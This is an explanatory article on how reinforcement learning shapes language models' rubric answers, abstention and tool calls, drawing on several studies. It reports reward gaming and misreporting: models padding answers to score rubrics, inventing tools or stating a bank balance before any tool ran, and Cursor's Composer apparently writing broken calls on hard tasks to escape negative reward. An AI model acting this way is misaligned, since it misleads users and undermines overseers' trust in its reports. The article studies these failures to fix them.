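For a prompt about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that misses a criterion worth 10 in the emergency group loses about 4% of the reward (10/233) under the ordinary sum, but about 25% (59/233) under ProRubric. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit whatever else the answer contains. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

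The researchers compared this with several simpler changes. All the figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria in groups, no rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
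| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus a general criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus a general criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost and slightly increased coverage. In medicine, though, asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score worked equally well and needed no regrouping. The gain seems to come mainly from no longer having the judge score each criterion separately and add up the results.

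In the last two rows, every rubric has an added criterion that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because it is so close to what the physician criteria test. That overlap matters less to a company deciding what to put in its rubrics, because one general criterion covers many requests that nobody listed in advance.

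*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats length as a symptom of the problem, not its cause, because shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so excess length could explain part of the drop in appropriateness.

Even ProRubric left the model well below its starting point, because adding up the groups still rewards extra material. Stopping early also helps less here than it did against a weak verifier, because in a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

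### Where rubric training still helped

The same project trained separate models for writing, dialogue, medicine and science, and tested them on benchmarks outside the training data. The weighted sum improved most scores.

| Benchmark (4-billion-parameter models) | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing) | 49.2 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Creative-v3 (creative writing) | 27.9 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
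| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 12.9 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 41.1 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 51.8 | 62.9 | 61.1 |

The medical model's score on MedQA, which uses no rubric, fell by 2.6 points, and all three runs scored below the untrained model. At 8 billion parameters, the fall was only 0.2 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the other test without a rubric, the average score rose, although one of the three runs scored below the untrained model. The weighted sum did better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, possibly because ResearchQA rewards broad coverage.

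The researchers also measured appropriateness in all four domains, using general criteria such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't have a firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

*Autorubric* (2026) provides some evidence that rubric training need not make a model worse outside its rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, and tested it on IFEval, a separate benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as restrictions on punctuation. Pass rates rose or stayed level for eight of nine types of instruction, and the largest gain was 4.5 points. The overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

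The trained model's answers to held-out prompts also became a third shorter, falling from an average of 1,097 tokens to 733, so rubric training doesn't always produce longer replies. This was one short run, and Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure its gain on the original task. That gain, from 0.756 to 0.795, is therefore probably too high. IFEval also tests whether a model follows instructions it is able to follow, which is different from recognising a request it can't fulfil.

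### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested that ability directly. They started with about 40,000 competition maths problems and had a language model make some of them unsolvable by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague or impossible, referring to something the problem never mentioned, or removing the question itself. Every prompt told the model being studied to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

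Four small models trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older RL method than GRPO, almost stopped declining to answer when all their training problems were solvable. On unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Every training prompt included the option to say "I don't know", but choosing it never earned a reward.

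Replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarding "I don't know" as the answer to them largely reversed the effect. The table shows results for the same model.

| Test | Trained on solvable problems only | 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Altered competition problems declined | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
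| GSM8K (grade-school maths) correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) correct | 57% | 50% |

The improvement on factual questions is impressive because the training contained only maths, but the test had no answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would also score close to 100%. The right proportion of unsolvable problems also depends on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model hardly changed at 10% and needed about 30%.

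*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

"I don't know" is an honest response to an ambiguous request, but not a very helpful one. The model should ask the customer with two blue jackets which one they mean. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model both for declining unanswerable queries and for identifying what information is missing. Their 3-billion-parameter model improved at both and still performed well on answerable queries. Rewards that favour asking can also make a model ask too many clarifying questions, as the software company Cursor found with its coding model Composer.

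### Requests that no tool can fulfil

When a model acts through tools, a wrong guess can lead it to report falsely that it has done something. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built two tests from 296 tools. In one, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. The correct response in both is to say the necessary tool isn't available. A language-model judge counted a failure whenever the model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one. The retailer's equivalent would be a model that tells a customer it has changed their address when it has no way to do so.

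Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, with and without a written reasoning step before each call. They then tried two remedies on the model that reasons first. One was an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide. The other was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on held-out tool tasks |
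|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| RL with reasoning, plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| RL with reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model that failed every irrelevant-tool test had improved from 13.6 to 23.5 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use over several exchanges. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell by just 2.6 points, so a general loss of the ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the failures. RL on maths problems without tools also raised both failure rates.

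Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is more closely linked to the problem than RL in general. The comparison supports this only partly, because the model trained without reasoning also learned much less of the task, so part of the difference may reflect how far training changed each model. Qwen3-8B, a newer model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, allows a cleaner comparison. Turning reasoning on raised its failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool. The high rates in the table may therefore not be typical of newer models.

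DPO reduced the failures but also erased nearly half of the gain in task reward, and the model still failed more often than it had before RL. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but their evidence does not establish this, because they did not try including requests with missing tools in the RL training and rewarding the model for declining them. That approach worked for unsolvable maths problems, though it lowered accuracy by a few points.

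## How training can produce malformed tool calls

The model has to write each tool call in a form that the harness will accept. Training can weaken this ability, because an attempt's score depends partly on how the surrounding software handles a malformed call. The harness may reject the call or quietly repair it. The training software may then count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out.

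### From generated text to an executed call

A call to the retailer's refund function goes through these steps:

1. The harness puts the function's name, description and schema into the prompt.
2. The model writes its reply one token at a time. To make a call, it writes an opening marker, the function's name and arguments, and a closing marker.
3. A parser looks for the markers and converts the text between them into structured data. If a bracket is missing, this step fails. If the opening marker is missing, the parser may treat the call as ordinary text and show it to the customer.
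4. Some harnesses repair what they can, for example by deleting an argument that they don't recognise.
5. The harness compares the arguments with the schema.
6. If they match, the harness runs the function and returns the result. If they don't, it returns an error message, and the model usually tries again.

Pi, an open-source harness for coding agents, lets developers give any tool a function that rewrites the raw arguments before the schema check. Pi's own file-editing tool uses this so that conversations saved under an older schema still work. The retailer could have used the same technique to rename `order_id` to `order_ref`, and the refunds would have gone through.

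Repairing malformed tool calls complicates training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes software for training agents inside their harnesses, warns that the code handling tool calls may repair a response before the harness receives it. The next prompt then contains a call that the model didn't write. RL needs the exact tokens that the model generated and their probabilities, so the training software has to save them during generation. It can't safely reconstruct them from the conversation, because the same text can split into different tokens when it is tokenized again. If the software saves the original tokens, training credits the malformed call with whatever the repaired call achieved.

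Training on attempts that include retries can also make malformed calls more likely. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the model writes a malformed call, reads the error, corrects the call and completes a refund. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training makes the malformed call more likely along with the correction. Subtracting a little from the reward for each rejected call would favour attempts that get the call right the first time.

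### One group of eight attempts

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one refund task. One attempt contains a valid call and completes the refund, so it earns 1. Four contain valid calls but fail, perhaps by refunding the wrong item, and earn 0. The other three contain malformed calls. The table shows the advantages under different ways of handling those three.

| Treatment of malformed calls | Valid success | Each valid failure | Malformed calls | Malformed share after one step (from 37.5%) |
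|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | +2.00 | −0.50 | No update | 40.0% |
| Counted as 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 each | 36.1% |
| One repaired, which then succeeds | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 for the repaired call, −0.58 for the others | 42.1% |

When the software discards the malformed calls, five attempts remain, with a mean reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. When it counts them as 0, the advantages are the same as in the earlier example of one lucky guess among eight attempts. When the harness repairs one and the refund succeeds, the group has two successes, a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Training then reinforces the repaired call and the valid call equally.

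The last column comes from a simplified model with only three possible outputs: a valid success, a valid failure and a malformed call. Their starting probabilities match the group, at 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%. One training step changes them like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(0.1 × sum of the advantages for that output)

The new probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A real model has far more possible outputs, so only the direction of each change is informative.

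Discarding malformed calls can make them more common, even though they receive no update. Training makes valid attempts that fail less likely, and part of the probability they lose goes to malformed calls. In this model, a small training step makes malformed calls more common when valid attempts fail more often than they succeed, and rarer when successes outnumber failures. The problem therefore appears mainly on hard tasks.

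Scoring malformed calls as 0 reduces them here, but only because one attempt succeeded. If all eight attempts had scored 0, the group would have given no signal to discourage malformed calls. Giving malformed calls a lower score avoids this. With five valid failures at 0 and three malformed calls at −1, each malformed call has an advantage of −1.29. But each valid failure has an advantage of +0.77, so training also encourages correctly formatted calls that don't work. With a large penalty, the model could learn mostly to format calls correctly.

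### Broken calls on difficult tasks

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with users. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

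The simplified model produces the same pattern of broken calls without intention, though Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Training only has to make valid calls less likely on prompts that resemble those where valid calls failed earlier. The match isn't exact, since Jackson and colleagues don't name the RL algorithm. They also don't report how often the broken calls occurred or how completely the fix removed them.

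A benchmark that discards invalid calls would hide the problem and could show an improvement. In the group of eight, one of the five valid attempts succeeds, so the score is 20%. If training turns two of the valid failures into malformed calls, one of three valid attempts succeeds and the score rises to 33%, although the model still completes only one refund in eight.

### Invented fields in a file-editing tool

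The repair path may explain a stranger case, in which newer models formatted calls worse than older ones. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, investigated errors in Pi's file-editing tool. The tool takes a list of edits, each with the text to find and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added a field that the schema doesn't contain:

```json
{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
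```

Other invented fields included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`. In the invalid calls Ronacher inspected, the two required fields were byte-for-byte correct, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same kind of mistake, while older Claude models did not.

The error depended heavily on context. Ronacher could not reproduce it by starting a new conversation and asking for an edit. He needed transcripts from another user, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. The 20% figure therefore applies to one session and is not the model's general error rate.

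Ronacher thinks the malformed calls arise because Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its coding harness, or in something similar. He examined Claude Code's published but hard-to-read code and found that the harness accepts alternative argument names, converts values to the expected type, repairs broken Unicode and silently removes unknown fields. If training used a harness like this, a call with a stray field could still edit the file and earn the full reward. The attempt would get the same advantage as a clean call with the same result, so training would not favor the clean one. If every attempt in a group edited the file correctly, the group would provide no training signal.

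He also suspects that the models have overfitted to the edit tool in Claude Code, which takes the old and new text as separate arguments, plus an optional flag for replacing every match. When using Pi's schema, a model may still add an optional argument and make up a name for it. This would explain why the invented names vary, since training would not have taught the model any particular one.

Both explanations are hypotheses. Anthropic doesn't disclose the harness used in training, and the calls Claude Code accepts in use don't prove what training rewarded. Pi's schema is also harder to follow because the model has to write the replacement text as a string inside a list, with special characters escaped. The invented fields appear just after a long string ends, so this difficulty might explain where the errors occur, but not why older models avoided them.

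A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in a harness that removes unknown fields and one in a harness that rejects them, and then give both an unfamiliar schema. Nobody appears to have published such a test for this case. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, and there seem to be no comparable published tests of later Claude models. Ronacher left out Claude Fable because he wasn't sure whether the service would silently switch him to Opus. The OpenAI coding models he tried did not show the problem.

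According to Pi's *Changelog*, the developers had made the list of edits the only accepted form to reduce invalid calls, because models were mixing it up with an older form for single edits. This complicates tool design, because a schema that prevents errors in current models may cause errors in later ones.

Whatever the cause, a benchmark would count malformed tool calls as successes if its harness accepts or repairs them. Engineers who plan to use a different harness in production can check for malformed calls by saving each call before any repair and validating the saved version against the schema.

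### When the model stops producing usable calls

RL can add a stray field to an otherwise complete tool call, but it can also damage the format so badly that the model produces almost nothing. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-V3, a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if both its calls and the final state of the simulated system were correct, and 0 otherwise.

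They sorted the models' outputs into four groups:

- **Healthy tool calls** had matching markers and followed the schema.
- **Healthy responses** were ordinary text with no tool markers.
- **Polluted outputs** had markers that were missing or in the wrong place, such as an unclosed call in the middle of a sentence.
- **Collapsed outputs** contained almost nothing, for example the marker that opens a call followed immediately by the marker that ends the model's turn.

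In the run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, polluted outputs grew more common as training continued, and then collapsed outputs became dominant. The table shows average BFCL-V3 scores at the end of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| SFT on BFCL-V3 | 16.75 | 20.00 |
| GRPO alone | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.00 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.00 | 23.25 |
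| The same, plus written feedback on attempts | 25.75 | 19.50 |

The increase from 3.50 to 25.75 is the gain over an untrained model. GRPO alone reduced the score to zero.

Hao and colleagues then tested whether the smaller model had forgotten how to use tools or could no longer write calls in the training format. They gave it unfamiliar tools from another benchmark, ACEBench, in both the training format and ACEBench's own format.

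| Training of the smaller model | ACEBench in the training format | ACEBench in its own format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT on BFCL-V3 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT, plus written feedback | 25.8 | 12.0 |

After GRPO, the model failed every test in the training format but scored almost as well as the untrained model in the other format. If it had lost the ability to choose a tool and fill in the arguments, it should have failed in both. Most of the damage was therefore specific to the training format.

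The collapsed model kept roughly the skill it started with, so the test gives no sign that RL had taught it anything that the broken format was hiding. The untrained model also scored 0 on the multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's own format. The comparison therefore can't show whether any skill at longer tasks survived, even though the training was meant to improve that skill.

After SFT to repair the format, a model can look repaired in one harness but fail in another that expects calls in a different form. SFT kept the training format usable but reduced the score in the other format to 0. Alternating SFT with GRPO caused less damage, but that score still fell from 26.0 to 12.0.

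### Why the format collapses

Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to RL making certain control tokens, such as the markers, far too likely. The outputs they recorded fit this explanation, but they did not test it by holding the probabilities of those tokens steady during training.

A shortage of successful attempts probably contributed. If each of eight attempts succeeds 3.5% of the time, all eight fail in about 75% of groups (0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75), and those groups provide no training signal. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true share of all-failure groups was probably higher. A small number of groups therefore determines almost the whole direction of training. Once every attempt is an empty call, every group scores 0 and the reward can't correct the model.

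One variant replaced one of the eight attempts with a correct solution, so each group had a success to learn from. That model scored 23.2 on ACEBench in the training format, so it could still write usable calls, but it scored only 1.5 on BFCL-V3. Giving every group a learning signal may help protect the tool-call format, but it wasn't enough to teach these tasks.

Alternating RL with SFT worked better. When every attempt at a task failed, the researchers trained the model to imitate the correct solution. The most elaborate version also trained the model on GPT-5 mini's written analysis of the attempts. This helped the smaller model, but Qwen3-1.7B did better without it. The researchers tested these methods only on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so larger models may not need them.

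Qwen3-1.7B collapsed even when SFT came before GRPO. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts in the two stages. During RL, they inserted an empty reasoning section before each action to turn off the model's visible reasoning, but the SFT examples had no such section. A small difference in the template between training stages may therefore be enough to destabilise the format.

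Changing the markers doesn't necessarily help. *ParaVT* (2026) describes a model that uses tools to analyse video and whose native call marker is a single token. The researchers repeated SFT with a marker several tokens long, but whichever marker they trained the model to use, it sometimes produced the other. With the longer marker, only 7.2% of attempts contained any tool marker, compared with 14.4% for the native one.

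*ParaVT* suggests that RL strengthens single-token markers more efficiently than multi-token ones. For example, if every token has a probability of 90%, a single-token marker appears 90% of the time, but a four-token marker appears in full only 66% of the time. This could also make single-token markers easier to over-strengthen, which would fit what Hao and colleagues saw.

Verma describes another model that was supposed to write code edits several lines long, but whose outputs shrank to about four tokens. In 30 training steps, its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Verma attributes the collapse to the use of a pass-or-fail reward for tasks that the model almost never solved, together with the way the training limited the size of each update. The first part of this explanation is incomplete. Groups in which every attempt fails produce no advantage, which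 explains why the model learned nothing useful but not why its outputs became shorter. Something else must have caused that, perhaps the few groups with mixed results.

### Blocking malformed calls as the model writes

Constrained decoding can prevent many format errors without retraining the model. Before the model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, blocks the rest and rescales the probabilities:

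new probability of a permitted token = old probability / total probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose the model has just finished the replacement text in a call to Pi's editing tool. It assigns a probability of 70% to the bracket that closes the edit, 20% to a comma that would start another field and 10% to other tokens. The schema has no more fields, so the software blocks the comma. If the closing bracket is the only permitted token, its probability becomes 100%, and the model can't add `requireUnique`. For the retailer, the same method would block `order_id` and leave `order_ref` as the only way to name the order, if the schema is up to date.

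Anthropic's strict mode forces tool calls to follow their schema, and when Ronacher turned it on, the invented fields disappeared in his runs. In a later release, Pi began using schema-constrained generation by default for its editing tool and other built-in tools. This change isn't evidence for his theory about training, because the release notes give no reason for it and blocking a bad token works whatever caused the model to favour it.

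Constrained decoding guarantees only that a call will parse and match the schema, provided the software enforces every rule in the schema and the reply doesn't reach its length limit partway through. It doesn't determine whether the model should make a call. The software also has to detect when a call begins. OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models includes a marker that JSON will follow, which the software can use as the signal to start blocking tokens.

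Constrained decoding also has drawbacks. The software has to work out the permitted tokens at every step, which is harder with complicated schemas. Ronacher reports that Anthropic rejects strict-mode requests if the tool definitions are too complex, and he suspects that this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. Constrained decoding can also lower the quality of the output, because it blocks tokens one step at a time without accounting for how the permitted ones affect the rest of the output.

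This could happen in the bereaved customer example. Suppose the refund function has an extra argument, `pay_to`, which accepts only `original_card` or `store_credit`. The model would choose `store_credit` 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it would begin with `original` and nearly always continue with `_bank_account`, which isn't permitted. Only 1% of the calls beginning with `original` would end in `_card`.

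Without constrained decoding, the harness would reject about 89% of the calls, and 92% of the valid ones would specify store credit. With constrained decoding, the model can still start with `original`, because a permitted value begins that way. The software then blocks every continuation except `_card`, so 90% of the calls send the refund to a card that no longer exists. A rejected call would at least have shown that the tool couldn't do what the model was attempting.

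Constrained decoding during training can also hide a model's tendency to write malformed calls. If the software blocks every malformed call, RL has no examples of them to discourage, and the model may go back to writing them in a harness that doesn't block them.

A valid call can also be wrong in ways that no schema describes. The retailer's schema requires `amount` to be a number, so 250.00 passes even if the correct refund is 25.00. The harness can add some checks, such as whether the order belongs to the customer and whether the refund is larger than the payment. Other mistakes depend on what the user said earlier. In one of the attempts that Hao and colleagues analysed, a user asked the model to post a message from a social media account but hadn't given a password. The model tried to log in with the username "user" and the password "pass". Both were acceptable strings, but the model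 should have asked the user for the login details.

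## Noisy requests, misleading tool descriptions and failing services

A harness can reject a refund larger than the original payment, but it can't stop the payment service from timing out after a correct call. The customer's experience then depends on how the model responds to the error. The retailer's model was trained without any timeouts, and when one occurred, it told customers that their money was on its way.

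*When Simulation Lies* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) measures how tool-using models cope with service errors and other disturbances. Its benchmark, AgentRobustBench (RobustBench-TC in the paper's first version), starts with 199 undisturbed tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, the model sees a request and a list of tools, and must write the correct tool call. The researchers then disturbed these tasks in 22 ways, bringing the total to 3,721 samples.

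| What they changed | Examples | Number of types |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Typos in the request, reworded tool descriptions | 4 |
| Which tools it can choose | A second tool with the same name but the wrong arguments | 6 |
| The names and descriptions that guide its choice | A tool whose name suggests that it is cheap, although its description lists a higher cost | 6 |
| What happens after a call | A timeout or a server error | 6 |

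They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. A program, rather than a language-model judge, compared the tool name and arguments in each call with a stored answer. The program accepts calls in many formats, so the results show little about malformed calls.

Each type of disturbance has a link to a GitHub bug report or a published finding. Zhou and colleagues rechecked every report and replaced two that didn't match, but four types still rest on evidence that is only closely related. The reports are good evidence that these disturbances happen, but not of how often they happen or whether a better model would help. In one report, the software running the agent freezes when two servers offer tools with the same name, and no model could fix that. In another, a popular agent framework sets no time limit by default, so an agent can wait forever. The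 benchmark's timeout is easier to handle because the model gets a clear message that the call has failed.

### One request through a timeout

One of the published examples uses ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained with GRPO to write tool calls:

1. A user asks for their bank balance and gives an access token. The available tools include `QueryBalance`.
2. The model writes a correct call to `QueryBalance` with the token. In the same output, it adds that the balance is $1000.
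3. The harness intercepts the call and returns a message that the tool timed out.
4. The model gets one more turn, the recovery turn. It replies that there was a problem and asks the user for the token again.
5. The scoring program finds no tool call in the recovery turn and gives the attempt 0. Repeating the original call would have earned full credit.

The model stated the balance before any tool had run, so it must have made up the figure. The same output counts as correct on the undisturbed version of this task because the program checks only the call. A benchmark scored this way would also pass the retailer's model if it wrote a correct refund call but announced the refund before the payment service replied.

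Repeating a call after a timeout is safe for a balance lookup but risky for a refund, because the first payment may have gone through and a second call could pay the customer twice. The model should first check whether the refund exists, or the harness should attach a unique reference to each refund so that the payment service can ignore duplicates. AgentRobustBench would mark a model that checks first as wrong, because its call doesn't match the stored answer.

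### Which disturbances cost the most

Noisy text lowered accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points across the 21 models, and by less than 5 points in each. Extra tools lowered it by 15 points, service errors by 29, and misleading tool names or descriptions by 41.

The small loss for noisy text combines the effects of typos and rewording. Typos alone lowered scores by about 8 points, while rewording the request or the descriptions usually made little difference. Some of the drop from typos may come from flaws in the test rather than in the models. In one sample, the typos changed the names of a patient and a doctor, which the model needed as arguments.

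The 41-point loss from misleading names and descriptions should be interpreted more cautiously. One test with abbreviated names asks for the capital of Brazil. The researchers keep the original tool, `country_info.capital`, but add another called `cou_info.cap` and accept only the new one as correct. A model that calls the original tool with the right argument scores 0, although nothing in the request gives it a reason to prefer the new one. The average loss is 55 points in the two types of test that use abbreviated names, and about 31 points in the others.

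That is still a large loss, and the remaining tests suggest one cause is that models rely on a tool's name even when its description contradicts it. In these tests, the user might ask for the cheapest option, and a wrong tool has a name ending in `_Budget`. The average loss was about 36 points with suggestive names like this and 26 points when the wrong tool's name ended in a neutral `_1`. o4-mini lost much less, about 13 points on average across both versions.

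These losses also come from comparing different sets of tasks. The undisturbed score includes 51 tasks from the ToolEyes benchmark, but the tests with extra tools or misleading descriptions leave them out because they don't have a single correct tool to imitate. If the ToolEyes tasks are harder or easier than the rest, the measured losses will be too small or too large, respectively. The service-error tests use all 199 tasks, so they don't have this problem.

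### Service errors are not all alike

Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between types of service error as small compared with the differences between models, but their detailed results show large differences between error types too.

| Error returned after the first call | Average loss (points) | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Response that the harness can't read | 14 | Repeat the call if that is safe |
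| Timeout | 15 | Repeat the call if that is safe |
| Server error | 23 | Repeat the call if that is safe |
| Response that doesn't match its schema | 30 | Repeat the call, or use another tool |
| Too many requests | 43 | Wait, then repeat the call |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 49 | Get new credentials or tell the user |

The last two errors account for much of the overall loss, and the scoring is questionable for both. A program that immediately repeats a call with rejected credentials earns full credit, while a model that tells the user about the problem earns nothing. The average loss is about 21 points across the other four errors, compared with 29 across all six.

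The schema error also differs from the retailer's renamed refund argument. The model gets a message that the tool's response has the wrong fields, but the arguments it has to send stay the same. Repeating the old call is therefore correct here, but would fail after the retailer renames `order_id` to `order_ref`.

### What larger models did better

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that several models got right. LoopTool and MUA-RL are families of tool-using models that other researchers trained from Qwen3 with RL. Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

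| Model | No error | Timeout | Server error | Unreadable response | Schema mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 66.8 | 37.2 | 58.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 47.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 69.8 | 44.2 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 54.3 | 53.3 | 60.3 | 37.2 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 67.8 | 48.2 |
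| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 66.8 | 52.3 |

Qwen3-32B was better than Qwen3-8B when nothing went wrong, but about 20 points worse after a timeout. LoopTool showed a similar pattern, while the larger MUA-RL model did slightly better than the smaller one. Size helped more consistently when there were extra tools. Increasing the model size from 8 to 32 billion parameters reduced the loss from 17 points to 10 for Qwen3, from 17 to 12 for LoopTool and from 16 to zero for MUA-RL.

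A model that copes with one kind of error may not cope with another. Qwen3.5-9B's score didn't drop after a timeout but fell 44 points after an unreadable response, even though repeating the call was the right action in both cases. An engineer who tested it only with timeouts would miss this weakness.

MUA-RL-32B scored higher after an unreadable response than with no error. The difference is within the margin of error, but it could be real, because an error gives the model a second attempt at a call it may have got wrong the first time.

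### Better benchmark scores and worse recovery

Three of the models come from ToolRL, a published recipe that uses GRPO to train small models on tool calls. The reward gives up to 1 point for the format and up to 3 for the right tool and arguments. Comparing these models with their versions before this training shows the retailer's problem on a small scale.

| Starting model | No error, before RL | No error, after RL | Service errors, before RL | Service errors, after RL |
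|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3 | 70.4 | 36.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8 | 63.8 | 37.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 33.2 |

All three models improved on undisturbed tasks and became worse at recovering from service errors, although the change for Llama is too small to mean much. A likely reason is that the training tasks were fixed text, so the models were rewarded for correct calls and never had to respond to an error.

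Each model's average accuracy across all 22 types of disturbance rose after RL. Not every kind of RL harms recovery, either. After service errors, MUA-RL scored 7 points higher than the matching Qwen3 model at 8 billion parameters and 9 points higher at 32 billion, but 7 points lower at 14 billion. MUA-RL's training used conversations with simulated users, which may have given it more practice at continuing after something unexpected.

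### Training on disturbed tasks

Robotics researchers often train a robot in simulation before using it in the real world. Because a simulator never matches reality exactly, they use domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's friction, masses, lighting and other properties at random so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has practised on.

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to ToolRL to produce ToolRL-DR, which keeps the starting model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct), the reward and the training settings but changes the tasks. ToolRL-DR-Full uses about 3,900 disturbed training tasks and no undisturbed ones, while ToolRL-DR-Mixed uses about 2,000 of each. The disturbances are noisy text, extra tools and misleading tool descriptions. Neither version includes service errors, because these occur only after a tool call and the training tasks have no tools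 to run.

| Accuracy (%) | Before RL | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR-Mixed | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 60.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Noisy text | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Extra tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Misleading names or descriptions | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| Service errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |

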